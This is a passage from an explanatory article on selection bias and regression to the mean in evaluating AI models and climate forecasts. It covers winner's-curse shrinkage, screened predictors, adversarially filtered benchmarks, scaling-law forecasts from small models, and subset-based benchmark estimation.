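Here *s*² is the variance of the true rates across task types, and *e*² is the variance that luck adds to each observed rate. With *n* attempts per type, *e*² is the average of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is a type's true rate.

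In the coin-flip example, *s*² is zero, so *r* is zero and every score shrinks to 50%. If the true rates instead had a standard deviation of 15 points around 50%, *r* would be 0.50 with ten attempts per type and 0.80 with forty. A type with an observed rate of 80% would have an expected true rate of 65% after ten attempts, or 74% after forty.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) tested a version of this formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test. With 16 test questions, only 1% to 51% of the best rewrite's measured lead over its batch average remained on other questions, depending on the set-up. When Hu and Tang shrank the measured leads using an *r* estimated from the same run, the average lead was within 0.6 points of the true figure, but without shrinkage it was off by 5 points.

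The bias also grows with the number of candidates. If *K* candidates are equally good and luck follows a bell curve, the highest score is too high by *κ* × *e* on average, where *κ* is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard bell curve. *κ* is 1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. In the coin-flip example, *e* is 16 points after ten attempts, so on average the highest-scoring of four task types would look 16 points better than it is, and the highest-scoring of 16 would look 28 points better. Quadrupling the attempts halves *e* and so halves the bias. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points too high when the models had used 16 questions to choose them, and 1 to 5 points too high when they had used 256.

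Extra candidates increase the bias only if the evaluator keeps a fixed number of winners. If she used a fixed cut-off instead and started with 1,000 coin-flip task types, she would keep about 172, and they would still average 74%.

Picking the top model from a leaderboard has the same effect as picking the top task. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified when two of its 173 listed models shared the lead at 79.2%. They drew 268 tasks at random from the benchmark's 500, allowing repeats, ranked the models on that sample, and measured how far the winner's score on it exceeded the same model's score on the full set. They did this 5,000 times, rescaled the result to 500 tasks, and estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to the leaders' scores.

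That is much less than the formula gives for 173 equal and independent models, because most of the 173 are too far behind to win by luck, and luck that all the models share doesn't change who wins. But it is still large compared with the progress people read off the leaderboard. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The bias falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so cutting it to 0.3 points would take about 4,500 tasks.

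### Random numbers that seem to predict the monsoon

Forecasters face the same problem when they choose predictors. They may have 50 to 150 years of records and thousands of possible predictors, such as sea temperatures in different places and months. In *Screening*, DelSole and Tippett (2022) use the term to mean measuring something in many samples and then selecting the extreme ones. They warn that the resulting bias is often much larger than people would guess.

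DelSole (2010), in *Pitfalls of Statistical Prediction*, demonstrates this with an example he developed with Jagadish Shukla. If 20 predictors have no connection with rainfall, there is still a 64% chance that at least one passes the usual 5% significance test. DelSole generated 200 series of random numbers and picked the one that correlated best with India's monsoon rainfall over 57 years. The correlation was 0.38, which is about what we should expect by chance. Over 57 years, correlations between unrelated series have a standard deviation of about 0.13, and the best of 200 should be about 2.75 standard deviations above zero, or 0.37.

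The winning series also appeared to have skill under *cross-validation*, a standard check against fitting a forecast too closely to old data. In the leave-one-out version, the forecaster sets aside one year, fits an equation to the other 56, predicts the missing year, and repeats this for every year. Each equation was fitted without the year it predicted, but DelSole had already used that year when he picked the series for its match with all 57 years.

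The same thing can happen with real data. DelSole built two predictors from maps showing where sea temperatures had correlated with monsoon rainfall. They accounted for 74% of the variation in rainfall from 1950 to 1989 and did well in cross-validation. But when he used them to forecast 1990 to 2006, which he had held back, the correlation between forecast and actual rainfall was −0.12. He also compared the predictors behind an official Indian monsoon forecast with the six best of 200 random series, and concluded that some official forecasts are consistent with having no skill once the screening of predictors is taken into account.

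Screening can change which forecasting method looks best. In *Seasonal prediction of Horn of Africa long rains using machine learning*, Deman, Koppa and colleagues (2022) tried to forecast rainfall in March, April and May up to three months ahead. They had 34 years of data and compared four statistical methods with the physics-based seasonal hindcasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

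Deman and colleagues first chose the predictors that correlated with rainfall over all 34 years and only then cross-validated, as many earlier studies had done. The statistical methods often beat the physics-based system, and the best frequently had correlations with actual rainfall above 0.4. They then divided the years into five groups, or *folds*, and chose the predictors for each fold using only the other years. This time, correlations rarely exceeded 0.2, some were negative, and all four statistical methods did worse than the physics-based system.

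The stricter procedure is at a slight disadvantage because it chooses predictors from about 27 years of data, while a forecaster today could use all 34. That seems unlikely to explain such a large drop. Deman and colleagues don't conclude that machine learning is useless for forecasting this rainfall, and 34 years is very little data to learn from.

### Hindcasts and real forecasts

Hindcasts can also use information from the future even when nobody has screened predictors. A seasonal climate model starts close to the observed state of the ocean, then drifts towards its own, slightly wrong climate. Forecasters correct for this drift by subtracting the model's average forecast over some reference period. For a real forecast, that period must be in the past, but people who assess hindcasts often use the average over the years they are testing, which includes years after each forecast.

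Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2021), in *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading*, measured how much forecasts seem to improve when they are corrected using the same years they are tested on. They tested nine climate models' forecasts of the Pacific temperatures that define El Niño for 1999 to 2016, after correcting them in two ways. A "fair" correction used the models' forecasts for 1982 to 1998, and an "unfair" one used the test years themselves. Six months ahead, the unfair correction gave better forecasts for almost every model. For four of the nine, it was closer to the actual temperature in about 80% of comparisons. After the fair correction, one model's forecasts were about 1 °C too warm on average, a serious error because 0.5 °C above normal is enough to count as El Niño.

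The comparison between models is still unfair when they all get the same unfair correction. Two models were among the best after the unfair correction but among the worst after the fair one, because their drift had changed more between the two periods. Cross-validation did almost nothing to fix this. Risbey and colleagues left out the seven years around each forecast, but the average still came from the test period.

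The unfair method is still useful because it indicates how good the forecasts could be if the models' builders removed the drift, and it gives a steadier estimate of the drift when the archive is short. With a short archive, the fair method's result can also depend on which period is used for testing. When Risbey and colleagues looked only at how well the models predicted the start of El Niño events, the models beat a simple regression, but they only tied with it when the two periods swapped roles. The test period contained only about half a dozen such forecasts.

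Using hindcasts to decide which places to leave out is riskiest for long-range forecasts, because the advantage of the unfair correction grew with the lead time. A region could stay in colour on a six-month map because of a correction that no forecaster could have made at the time. Hindcasts can also understate skill if the years they cover happened to be hard to predict.

### Remedies and their costs

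For an AI model, the simplest remedy is to run the kept tasks again. In the coin-flip example, this takes 170 attempts beyond the original 1,000, and the score falls from 74% to about 50%. Rerunning removes only the luck that varies between attempts. If a model gives the same answer every time, the luck comes from which questions the evaluator included, so she needs new questions of the same kind. Weather forecasters can't rerun a winter, so they would have to wait a year for each new result.

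They can split the record instead, using some years to choose and others to score. With 34 years, that leaves 17 for each job, which makes both the choice and the score less reliable. *Predictor selection* (Tippett, 2010) describes a forecaster who fits several models to one set of years, picks the one that does best on a second set, and then needs a third set to find out how good that model is. In Tippett's example, each model is a list of 20 random numbers, and after generating enough lists, the forecaster will find one that matches the last 20 years.

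Scoring on separate data removes the bias, but a single score can still be far off. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 questions not used to choose them. The measured gain was no longer biased on average, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

Repeating the choice inside each fold, as Deman and colleagues did, uses the data more efficiently because every year is used for testing, but it takes more computing time. Their design had five outer folds for scoring and usually four inner ones for tuning, so each setting needed about 20 fits. The chosen predictors can also differ between folds, so the final score describes the method of choosing predictors rather than any one set of them. If conditions drift over time, as in the El Niño forecasts, every choice and correction should use only earlier years.

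McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, propose a correction that needs no new data and no extra runs. They start from the estimated advantage of each of *K* candidates over a baseline, and calculate how large the biggest advantage should be if none of the candidates is really better:

threshold = *σ* × Φ⁻¹((*K* − 0.5) / *K*)

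Here *σ* is the spread of the estimated advantages, measured on the better half of the candidates, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For 100 candidates, Φ⁻¹(0.995) is 2.58. In the coin-flip example, *σ* is about 16 points, so the threshold is 41 points above the average, and only a task type with ten successes out of ten would exceed it.

If the winner's advantage is below the threshold, McLatchie and Vehtari treat the candidates as practically equivalent. When they add predictors to a model one at a time, they subtract 1.5 times the threshold from any gain below it. This correction takes seconds or minutes, while a single ordinary cross-validated search can take hours and a nested one many times longer.

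The method assumes that the candidates' errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped. It includes a check for when to switch to a slower method, but the check needs at least ten candidates. The factor of 1.5 rests on a single published example. In simulations with as many predictors as data points, the correction was too small, and on one of four real datasets it was too large. The threshold is what luck produces on average, so the best of many equally good candidates will exceed it by luck about 39% of the time. The formula applies to a single winner, so an evaluator who keeps 17 task types would do better to shrink each score with *r*.

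None of this is necessary if the evaluator chooses the cases without looking at their scores. Deman and colleagues took some of their predictors from the regions that supply the Horn of Africa's moisture, which they identified by tracing air movements. They didn't have to repeat that choice in each fold, because it didn't depend on any correlation with the rainfall. Choosing this way requires prior knowledge of the subject. An evaluator of AI models who lacks it can usually collect fresh attempts, which seems the best option because it requires the fewest assumptions.

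### Keeping the tasks that earlier models failed

AI researchers also do the reverse and keep only what models got wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very difficult questions from experts in dozens of subjects. The researchers first tried each question on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. They did this because the best models were scoring over 90% on older tests such as MMLU, which left little room to measure improvement. A test made up of questions that leading models failed leaves plenty of room for new abilities to show up.

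When an evaluator keeps only the questions a model failed, regression to the mean pushes later scores up. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and the evaluator keeps the ones it fails on a single try. About 800 remain, and the model's score on them is 0%. If the same model tries them again, it gets about 20%. A successor with the same ability would also get about 20%, and anyone who compared that with the original 0% would wrongly conclude that the successor was better.

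Screening out questions that models can answer also distorts comparisons with people. Phan and colleagues interpret the models' low scores as a significant gap between models and human experts. The gap may well have been real, but the screening would create one even if the models and experts were equally able. Suppose a model and an expert each know the answers to 70% of a pool of questions, independently of each other. If the evaluator drops every question the model can answer, the model scores zero on the rest and the expert still scores 70%.

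The models in Phan and colleagues' tests were also badly overconfident, with calibration errors above 70%. *Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence, will get about 20 wrong. If it were scored only on those 20, it would look badly overconfident, with 80% confidence and no correct answers. Some of the overconfidence measured in the models that did the screening may therefore come from the subset rule, which selected questions they had answered wrong.

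The choice of filtering model can also affect how other models rank. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, took four language tests and used each of 18 models in turn to filter out the easy questions. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and the scores were so close that a few questions could change the order. Rankings varied with the filtering model, and a model did especially badly when it shared a base model with the filtering model.

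Filtering also favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed about the right answer. This is to be expected, since a good model will often be marked wrong on a faulty question, as o3 was on SWE-bench Verified. Phan and colleagues tried to guard against such errors with two stages of expert review and a period of public correction. Phang and colleagues urge researchers to keep these problems in mind when comparing models on filtered tests, though they don't reject such tests.

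The safest comparison on such a test is between two newer models that had no part in the screening and don't share a base model with those that did. But this comparison can't show that one of the newer models has lost an ability if the screening removed every task that depends on it.

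## Forecasting a larger model's score from tasks that smaller models can do

Training a large AI model is expensive, so developers try to predict how good it will be. They train several much smaller models in the same way and plot each one's result against its *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations its training took. Then they fit a curve, called a *scaling law*, and extend it to the planned model's compute.

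Scaling laws work well for *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text and falls smoothly as compute grows. Scores on tasks are harder to forecast. Small models may all score zero on a difficult programming test, or about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, as they would by guessing. Almost any curve could follow from such flat scores, so forecasters tend to drop the tasks on which small models score this low. This is another record rule, with the small models as reference models and the large one as the target model.

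### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

While GPT-4 was still in training, OpenAI forecast how well it would do on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the curve as

−(average of log pass rate) = *α* × *C*⁻ᵏ

A problem's pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that succeed. *C* is compute, and *α* and *k* are positive constants. Suppose the left-hand side is 4 for a model with a millionth of GPT-4's compute and 2 for a model with a thousandth. A thousandfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side, so the forecast for GPT-4 is 1. The values 4, 2 and 1 correspond to typical pass rates of 2%, 14% and 37%.

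A single problem with a pass rate of zero would make the formula's average infinite, because the log of zero is minus infinity. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It suspected that the law also holds for the other problems, but very low pass rates were too hard to measure.

OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems from its forecasts and sorted the rest into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them. It published a chart for the third-easiest bucket, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that the other five forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest bucket. OpenAI doesn't explain this, but regression to the mean may have contributed. If OpenAI used the same results to sort the problems and to fit the curves, the easiest bucket would include some problems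 that small models had solved by luck.

OpenAI recorded its forecasts before training ended, so it couldn't have adjusted them to match the result. That makes them better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But the report gives no forecast for the 15 hardest problems, where a new ability would be most likely to show up. The forecast is also hard to convert into an ordinary score because it averages the logs of pass rates. Pass rates of 90% and 10% have the same average log as two pass rates of 30%, even though their ordinary average is 50%.

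OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. One example is Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds and ignore how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a curve fitted to the earlier models' scores would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### Keeping tasks that are clearly above chance

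In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) started with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored at least 10 percentage points above chance. They did this to make sure they were measuring "signal, not noise".

The threshold is sensible. On a four-option test with 400 questions, scores from random guessing have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a 10-point lead over chance is very unlikely to be luck. But the lead might not come from ability. If 60% of the correct answers on a yes-or-no test are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" will pass.

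Gadre and colleagues then forecast loss from compute, and the average error rate on the 17 tasks from the loss *L*:

error rate = *ε* − *k* × exp(−*γL*)

Here *ε*, *k* and *γ* are constants fitted to the smaller models. The error rate stays close to *ε* when the loss is high and drops faster and faster as the loss falls.

Researchers forecast the average error rate of a model with 6.9 billion parameters using a twentieth of the compute needed to train it. The forecast was off by 0.05% of the true value for models trained on one collection of web text, and by 0.14% and 2.94% for two others. Forecasts for single tasks were much worse. On the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, they were off by 26%, 80% and 82%. An average can be predictable even when its parts are not, so a forecast of the average doesn't help much if a developer wants to know about one ability.

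The forecast also relied on one fairly large model. When Gadre and colleagues left out a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which accounted for about nine tenths of the compute behind the curve, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. They report that including tasks near chance, such as the knowledge test MMLU, doesn't invalidate their results. But they left repeating the study with models that do well on MMLU to future work, so they didn't test whether the method can predict when a model will start scoring above chance.

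### How many tasks follow a smooth trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined all 46 tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, scores changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend, fell as models improved, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

Scores on a task can be well above chance and still not rise steadily. Lourie and colleagues found this for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, which was one of the 17 tasks that Gadre and colleagues kept. The same test had a clean trend in another group's results, but the two groups had set it up differently, for example by offering different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, showed a trend in Gadre and colleagues' study but not in the other group's, where the models' losses covered too narrow a range.

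The 39% may be too pessimistic for developers with larger models. The biggest model in the original study had 6.9 billion parameters, and some tasks may have shown no trend because they were too hard for all the models tested. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better methods could help. Two papers provide some evidence for this. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that the log of accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in compute when the ratio of training text to parameters is fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaced a fixed formula with a neural network that learns from the past scores and losses of many models. Its forecasts for 66 tasks were off by 1.99 points on average, compared with 3.56 for an ordinary S-shaped curve.

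Still, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a more recent review, calls the record of task forecasts mixed and concludes that choosing the metric carefully removes only some of the irregularity. According to *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026), experiments on small models can't by themselves establish that a result will hold at a larger scale, so researchers have to train larger models to check. This brings back the cost that they used small models to avoid.

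### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Part of the irregularity comes from how multiple-choice tests turn a model's probabilities into a score. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and each of three wrong answers 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. It gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct answer 6% but one of the wrong answers 8%, so it gets the question wrong even though its probability for the correct answer is three times as high.

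So to forecast the score, a developer also has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much less predictable this makes the score, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the options reduced that share to about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

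A smoother score doesn't solve this. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the Brier score, but it was little or no better than the 40% figure. It depends on the same wrong-answer probabilities. A developer could forecast the probability of the correct answer alone, which is much more regular, but most people want to know how many questions the model will get right.

### Sorting tasks by difficulty

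One curve for a whole test also mixes easy tasks, on which small models already score near the ceiling, with hard tasks, on which they have barely begun to improve. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) separate the two in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*. They trained eight models with 122 million to 12 billion parameters and used them to forecast the scores of a 70-billion-parameter model, which took about 27 times as much compute to train as the largest of the eight.

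They first had each small model try every task 100 times, which gave each task a list of pass rates from the smallest model to the largest. They removed the tasks that no small model ever solved, and grouped the others into clusters of at least ten tasks with similar lists. To each cluster they fitted the curve

accuracy = *g* + (1 − *g*) × exp(−*aC*⁻ᵇ − *c*)

where *g* is the score from guessing, *a* and *b* control how accuracy rises with compute, and *c* sets the ceiling. They kept only clusters whose curves rose clearly and had a high enough ceiling. With no guessing, for example, their limit of *c* below 1 excludes any cluster whose curve levels off below 37%. The kept clusters covered 94% of the tasks in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 77% of those in the mathematics test MATH, and 53% of those in the reasoning test BBH.

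Unlike OpenAI, Xu and colleagues did not stop at the subset. They drew a second curve that converts a score on the predictable tasks into a score on the full test. It passes through 0% and 100% at the ends, and they fitted the middle to the small models and to Qwen2-72B, an existing large model that served as an "anchor". These were the errors over eight tests, in percentage points:

| Method | Average error | Largest error |
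|---|---|---|
| Loss first, then score | 5.29 | 9.39 |
| One curve from compute to score | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| Clusters, without the anchor | 2.65 | 4.98 |
| Clusters, with the anchor | 1.55 | 2.68 |

The clusters and the anchor both improve the forecast. The anchor is especially helpful on MATH, where many of the hardest problems are outside the predictable subset, and it reduced the error there from 3.99 points to 0.79. The anchor, Qwen2-72B, was about as large as the target model and scored 53% on MATH, while the target scored 48%. Much of the forecast's information about the hard problems therefore came from a model that could already solve some of them. A developer whose next model will be far better than any existing one has no comparable model to use as an anchor.

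The method was less accurate when the target model was less like the small ones. For a model with a different architecture, the average error was 3.11 points and the largest was 8.11. When Xu and colleagues gave their models further training on better data, the forecasts were off by 2.18 points on average, and the forecast for TriviaQA, a trivia test, was 4.76 points too low.

### Abilities that appear late

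When a forecast for the kept tasks comes true, the developer learns that training went roughly as planned and that the abilities small models already had improved at the expected rate. Checking the forecast is valuable because a shortfall could be the first sign that something has gone wrong in a very expensive training run. But the result isn't direct evidence about the tasks that the small models couldn't do.

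As in the example of the 200 tasks, models with the same score on the kept tasks can have very different scores on the whole pool. A conversion curve like the one Xu and colleagues used still gives a single figure, because it relies on the assumption that the new model has the usual balance between predictable tasks and the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that large models may succeed on tasks where small models score zero, and that they can't estimate when such tasks will become solvable.

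Chance can also determine whether a small model has an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared groups of ten language models that differed only in their random starting values. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At the smaller sizes, some models learned to do this and others never did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten learned it, though at different points in training. If a small model has an even chance of learning a skill, a developer who trains only one model of that size will drop the task half the time. The risk of losing a task to bad luck rises if every small model must succeed, as OpenAI required, and falls if at least one must, as Gadre and colleagues required.

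Further training can bring out abilities too. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that training after the main run, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, can change its scores substantially while the compute in the forecast stays the same. Xu and colleagues tested their models without any instruction training, so their forecasts were for less finished models than a company would release.

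### Trying a task until the model succeeds

A score of zero often just means that the evaluator stopped too soon. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a 2% success rate, an evaluator needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. For a success rate of *p*, she needs about 3/*p* attempts, so a task with a 0.1% success rate takes about 3,000. After 149 failures in a row, she can be fairly confident that the rate is below 2%, but it could still be 1%.

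Finding one success is also much easier than measuring the success rate. In 149 attempts at a task with a 2% success rate, she will see three successes on average, and the standard error will be more than half the size of her estimate. To reduce it to a tenth, she needs 4,900 attempts.

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) keep hard tasks in the forecast by letting a model try each task until it has succeeded *r* times. If this takes *K* attempts, they estimate its success rate as *r*/*K*. They call this "infinite resolution" because in principle it can detect any success rate above zero. In practice, they set *r* to 1 or 2 and stop after 100,000 attempts.

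Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted a separate curve to each problem to forecast the results of a model with 2.4 billion. Their most accurate of four forecasts was for HumanEval, at 5.987% against a true figure of 5.990%. The other three were too high, by 3% of the true rate for HumanEval with models trained on a different mix of text, 2% for questions about dates, and 19% for naming films from emojis. The success rates on the date and emoji tasks were only about 0.3%, though, which an ordinary test would barely distinguish from zero. For problems with too few successes to fit a curve, they estimated the success rate from the model's loss on the correct answer.

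The estimate *r*/*K* is too high on average when *r* is small, because a lucky success on the first attempt counts as 100%. With *r* = 1, the average estimate is about 8% for a task with a 2% success rate and about 0.7% for one with a 0.1% rate. The overestimate is proportionally larger for weaker models, so it can make progress look slower than it is. An evaluator can remove this bias by waiting for at least two successes and using (*r* − 1)/(*K* − 1).

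Even with careful measurement, a larger model's score can be hard to forecast. In the usual law, success rates follow exp(−*cN*⁻ᵅ), where *N* is the number of parameters, so a graph of log(−log(success rate)) against log *N* is a straight line. Hu and colleagues drew this graph for eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples. On five of them, performance improved faster and faster as the models grew, which bent the line, so extending a straight line from the smaller models would have given forecasts that were too low. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Each task had only 20 questions, so the exact shapes of the curves are uncertain. Hu and colleagues also fitted these curves afterwards and did not use them to make forecasts.

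Repeated attempts don't work for multiple-choice questions, because a model that knows nothing will soon guess the right option. They can also be very expensive. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one attempt by a leading model at a simulated cyberattack from a UK AI Security Institute test costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000. At that price, 149 attempts would cost between $447,000 and $745,000. A small model would cost less per attempt but would probably need many more.

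### Giving small models part of the answer

Van Adrichem and colleagues propose a cheaper way to keep hard tasks in. They give small models hints, such as the first part of a worked solution or a solution with some of the words hidden, and measure how accuracy changes with the amount of help. Then they fit one S-shaped curve to all the results, in which accuracy depends on

*β*₁*C* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃

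Here *C* is the logarithm (to base 10) of compute, *H* is the amount of help, and the three *β*s are constants. Help and compute can substitute for each other. For example, if *β*₂ is three times *β*₁, increasing *H* from 0 to 1 improves accuracy as much as a thousandfold increase in compute. To forecast a large model's ordinary score, they enter its compute and set *H* to zero.

Hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3 across the model families and tests in the study. For example, an ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, which score close to zero on a mathematics competition, predicted that a model with 32 billion parameters would get almost everything right. The model scored 12%, and the forecast based on hints was off by 3 points.

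In another experiment, van Adrichem and colleagues forecast a model's score on the school mathematics test GSM8K from models with at most a thousandth of its compute, the same gap as in OpenAI's forecast. The true score was 25.9%. The forecast that used hints was within 3 points of this, while one from an ordinary curve was 13 points too low. Here the hints came from a stronger model that had seen the solution and influenced each word the small model wrote. The researchers also needed several copies of most of the small models, trained from different random starting values. With only one copy of each, the average error over a range of such forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

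Their main-text comparison excludes cases where even the largest model scored zero without hints, because they considered those trivial to predict. Because this is an outcome rule, the comparison shows how well the method forecasts abilities that did appear, but not how often it would forecast abilities that never appeared. The method also needs a correct worked solution for each problem, or a stronger model to supply the help, and developers may have neither for the hardest tasks.

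## Estimating a stronger model's ability from items chosen on weaker models

A scaling law predicts a model's score before anyone trains it. Once the model exists, an evaluator can test it directly, but a full test may take too much computing time. One 176-billion-parameter model needed 4,200 GPU hours to complete HELM, a large collection of language tests. The evaluator can avoid most of this computation by running a new model on a few dozen questions, called *items*, and estimating its score on the whole test from those.

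An evaluator usually relies on older models' results to choose the questions and to estimate a new model's ability. This works well when the new model resembles the older ones. But people often test a new model to find out whether it is better than all earlier models, and then the older results only show what weaker models could do.

### From a few questions to a full score

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, divide the job into two stages. The evaluator starts with a table showing which of a test's *N* questions each reference model got right. She first uses the table to choose *n* questions, then finds a formula for estimating a model's score on all *N* from its results on those *n*. After that, she only has to run the target model on the *n* questions and apply the formula.

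The *anchor points* method sorts the questions into groups that the reference models tended to get right or wrong together. It picks the most central question in each group as the anchor and weights it by the size of the group. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions splits into groups of 500, 300 and 200. If a new model gets the first and third anchors right, its estimated score is 70%. This estimate assumes that a model which solves the first anchor would also solve the other 499 questions in that group. That may be roughly true of the reference models but not of the new one.

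*Item-response methods* use the same kind of curve that Hofmann and colleagues fitted to 102 language models. The evaluator estimates each question's difficulty and discrimination from the reference models' results, then estimates the target model's ability from its answers to the chosen questions. Given these estimates, the curve gives the model's chance of solving each remaining question. A common version, gp-IRT, combines this estimate with a weighted average like the one for anchor points.

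A simpler method is to draw the *n* questions at random and fit a regression to the reference models:

estimated score = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *x*₁ is 1 if the model got the first question right and 0 if it didn't, and the *w*s are weights. There may be as many questions as reference models, so an ordinary regression would fit the noise. Researchers therefore use *ridge regression*, which penalises large weights.

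Bowyer and colleagues choose the questions with a method called *minimum redundancy maximum relevance*, or mRMR. It relies on *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. The method starts with the question that has the most mutual information with the overall score. It then repeatedly adds the question with the highest value of

(mutual information with the overall score) / (average mutual information with the questions already chosen)

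This favours questions that are informative about the score and don't overlap much with each other. The most accurate version, mRMR++, then uses a form of ridge regression that also accounts for pairs of questions.

A question that every reference model failed is useless to both mRMR and the regression. The reference models' results on it don't vary, so it has no mutual information with their scores. If a random sample includes it, ridge regression gives it a weight of zero, because any other weight would add to the penalty without improving the fit. A new model that solves the question therefore gets no credit, even though the evaluator paid to run the question and saw the model's correct answer.

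### Similar models and stronger models

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with full results from at least 84 models on each. They first assigned models at random, three quarters as reference models and one quarter as targets. Each method could use at most 50 questions per target model. They then repeated the comparison with the weakest half of the models as reference models and the strongest 30% as targets. These were the average errors, in percentage points, for some of the methods:

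| Method (50 questions) | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Augmented inverse propensity estimator | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Among similar models, adding a regression to a random sample reduced the error by 37% on average across the benchmarks. Choosing the questions carefully added little. Trying 10,000 random samples and keeping the one that predicted best raised the reduction only to 42%. A single random sample with regression also beat several methods that choose questions by clustering or optimisation.

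When the targets were stronger, the same regression's error was almost three times that of the plain average. Adding questions hardly helped the regression. Its error was still 11.1 points with 200 questions, while the plain average's had fallen to 2.0.

The regression fails here for the same reason that it works on similar models, which is that it pulls estimates towards the reference models' average. Suppose the reference models average 40% on a test, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the evaluator samples 50 questions. The luck of the draw adds an error of about 7 points to each model's sample score. The formula for regression to the mean gives *r* = 5² / (5² + 7²), or about 0.34, so the best estimate for another model from the same group is

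40 + 0.34 × (sample score − 40)

This reduces the typical error from about 7 points to 4. But if a new model can solve 70% of the test, it will score about 70% on the sample, and the formula will estimate 50%. Actual regressions weight each question separately, so they won't match this sketch exactly, but they are also fitted to what is normal for the reference models.

Bowyer and colleagues found the same pattern with different methods. They used 30 reference models and a tenth of the questions on seven tests from a public leaderboard. They report root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' averages.

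| Method (10% of questions) | Similar models | Weakest 50% → strongest 30% | Weakest 70% → strongest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR++ | 1.9 | 11.4 | 8.6 |
| Anchor points | 4.9 | 11.7 | 10.1 |
| gp-IRT | 2.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Random sample, plain average | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Augmented inverse propensity estimator | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

mRMR++ had the smallest error in the first column and one of the largest in the second. It also became much worse at ranking models. Among similar models, it put about 8% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 12% for the plain random sample. Among the strongest 30%, it got 24% wrong, while the random sample still got 12% wrong.

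Part of the problem is that mRMR, as Bowyer and colleagues found, concentrates on questions of medium difficulty, which separate the reference models best. If the reference models are weak, many of these questions will be easy for a strong model. A model much better or worse than the reference models may pass or fail every question in the subset, so Bowyer and colleagues advise against using it on such models.

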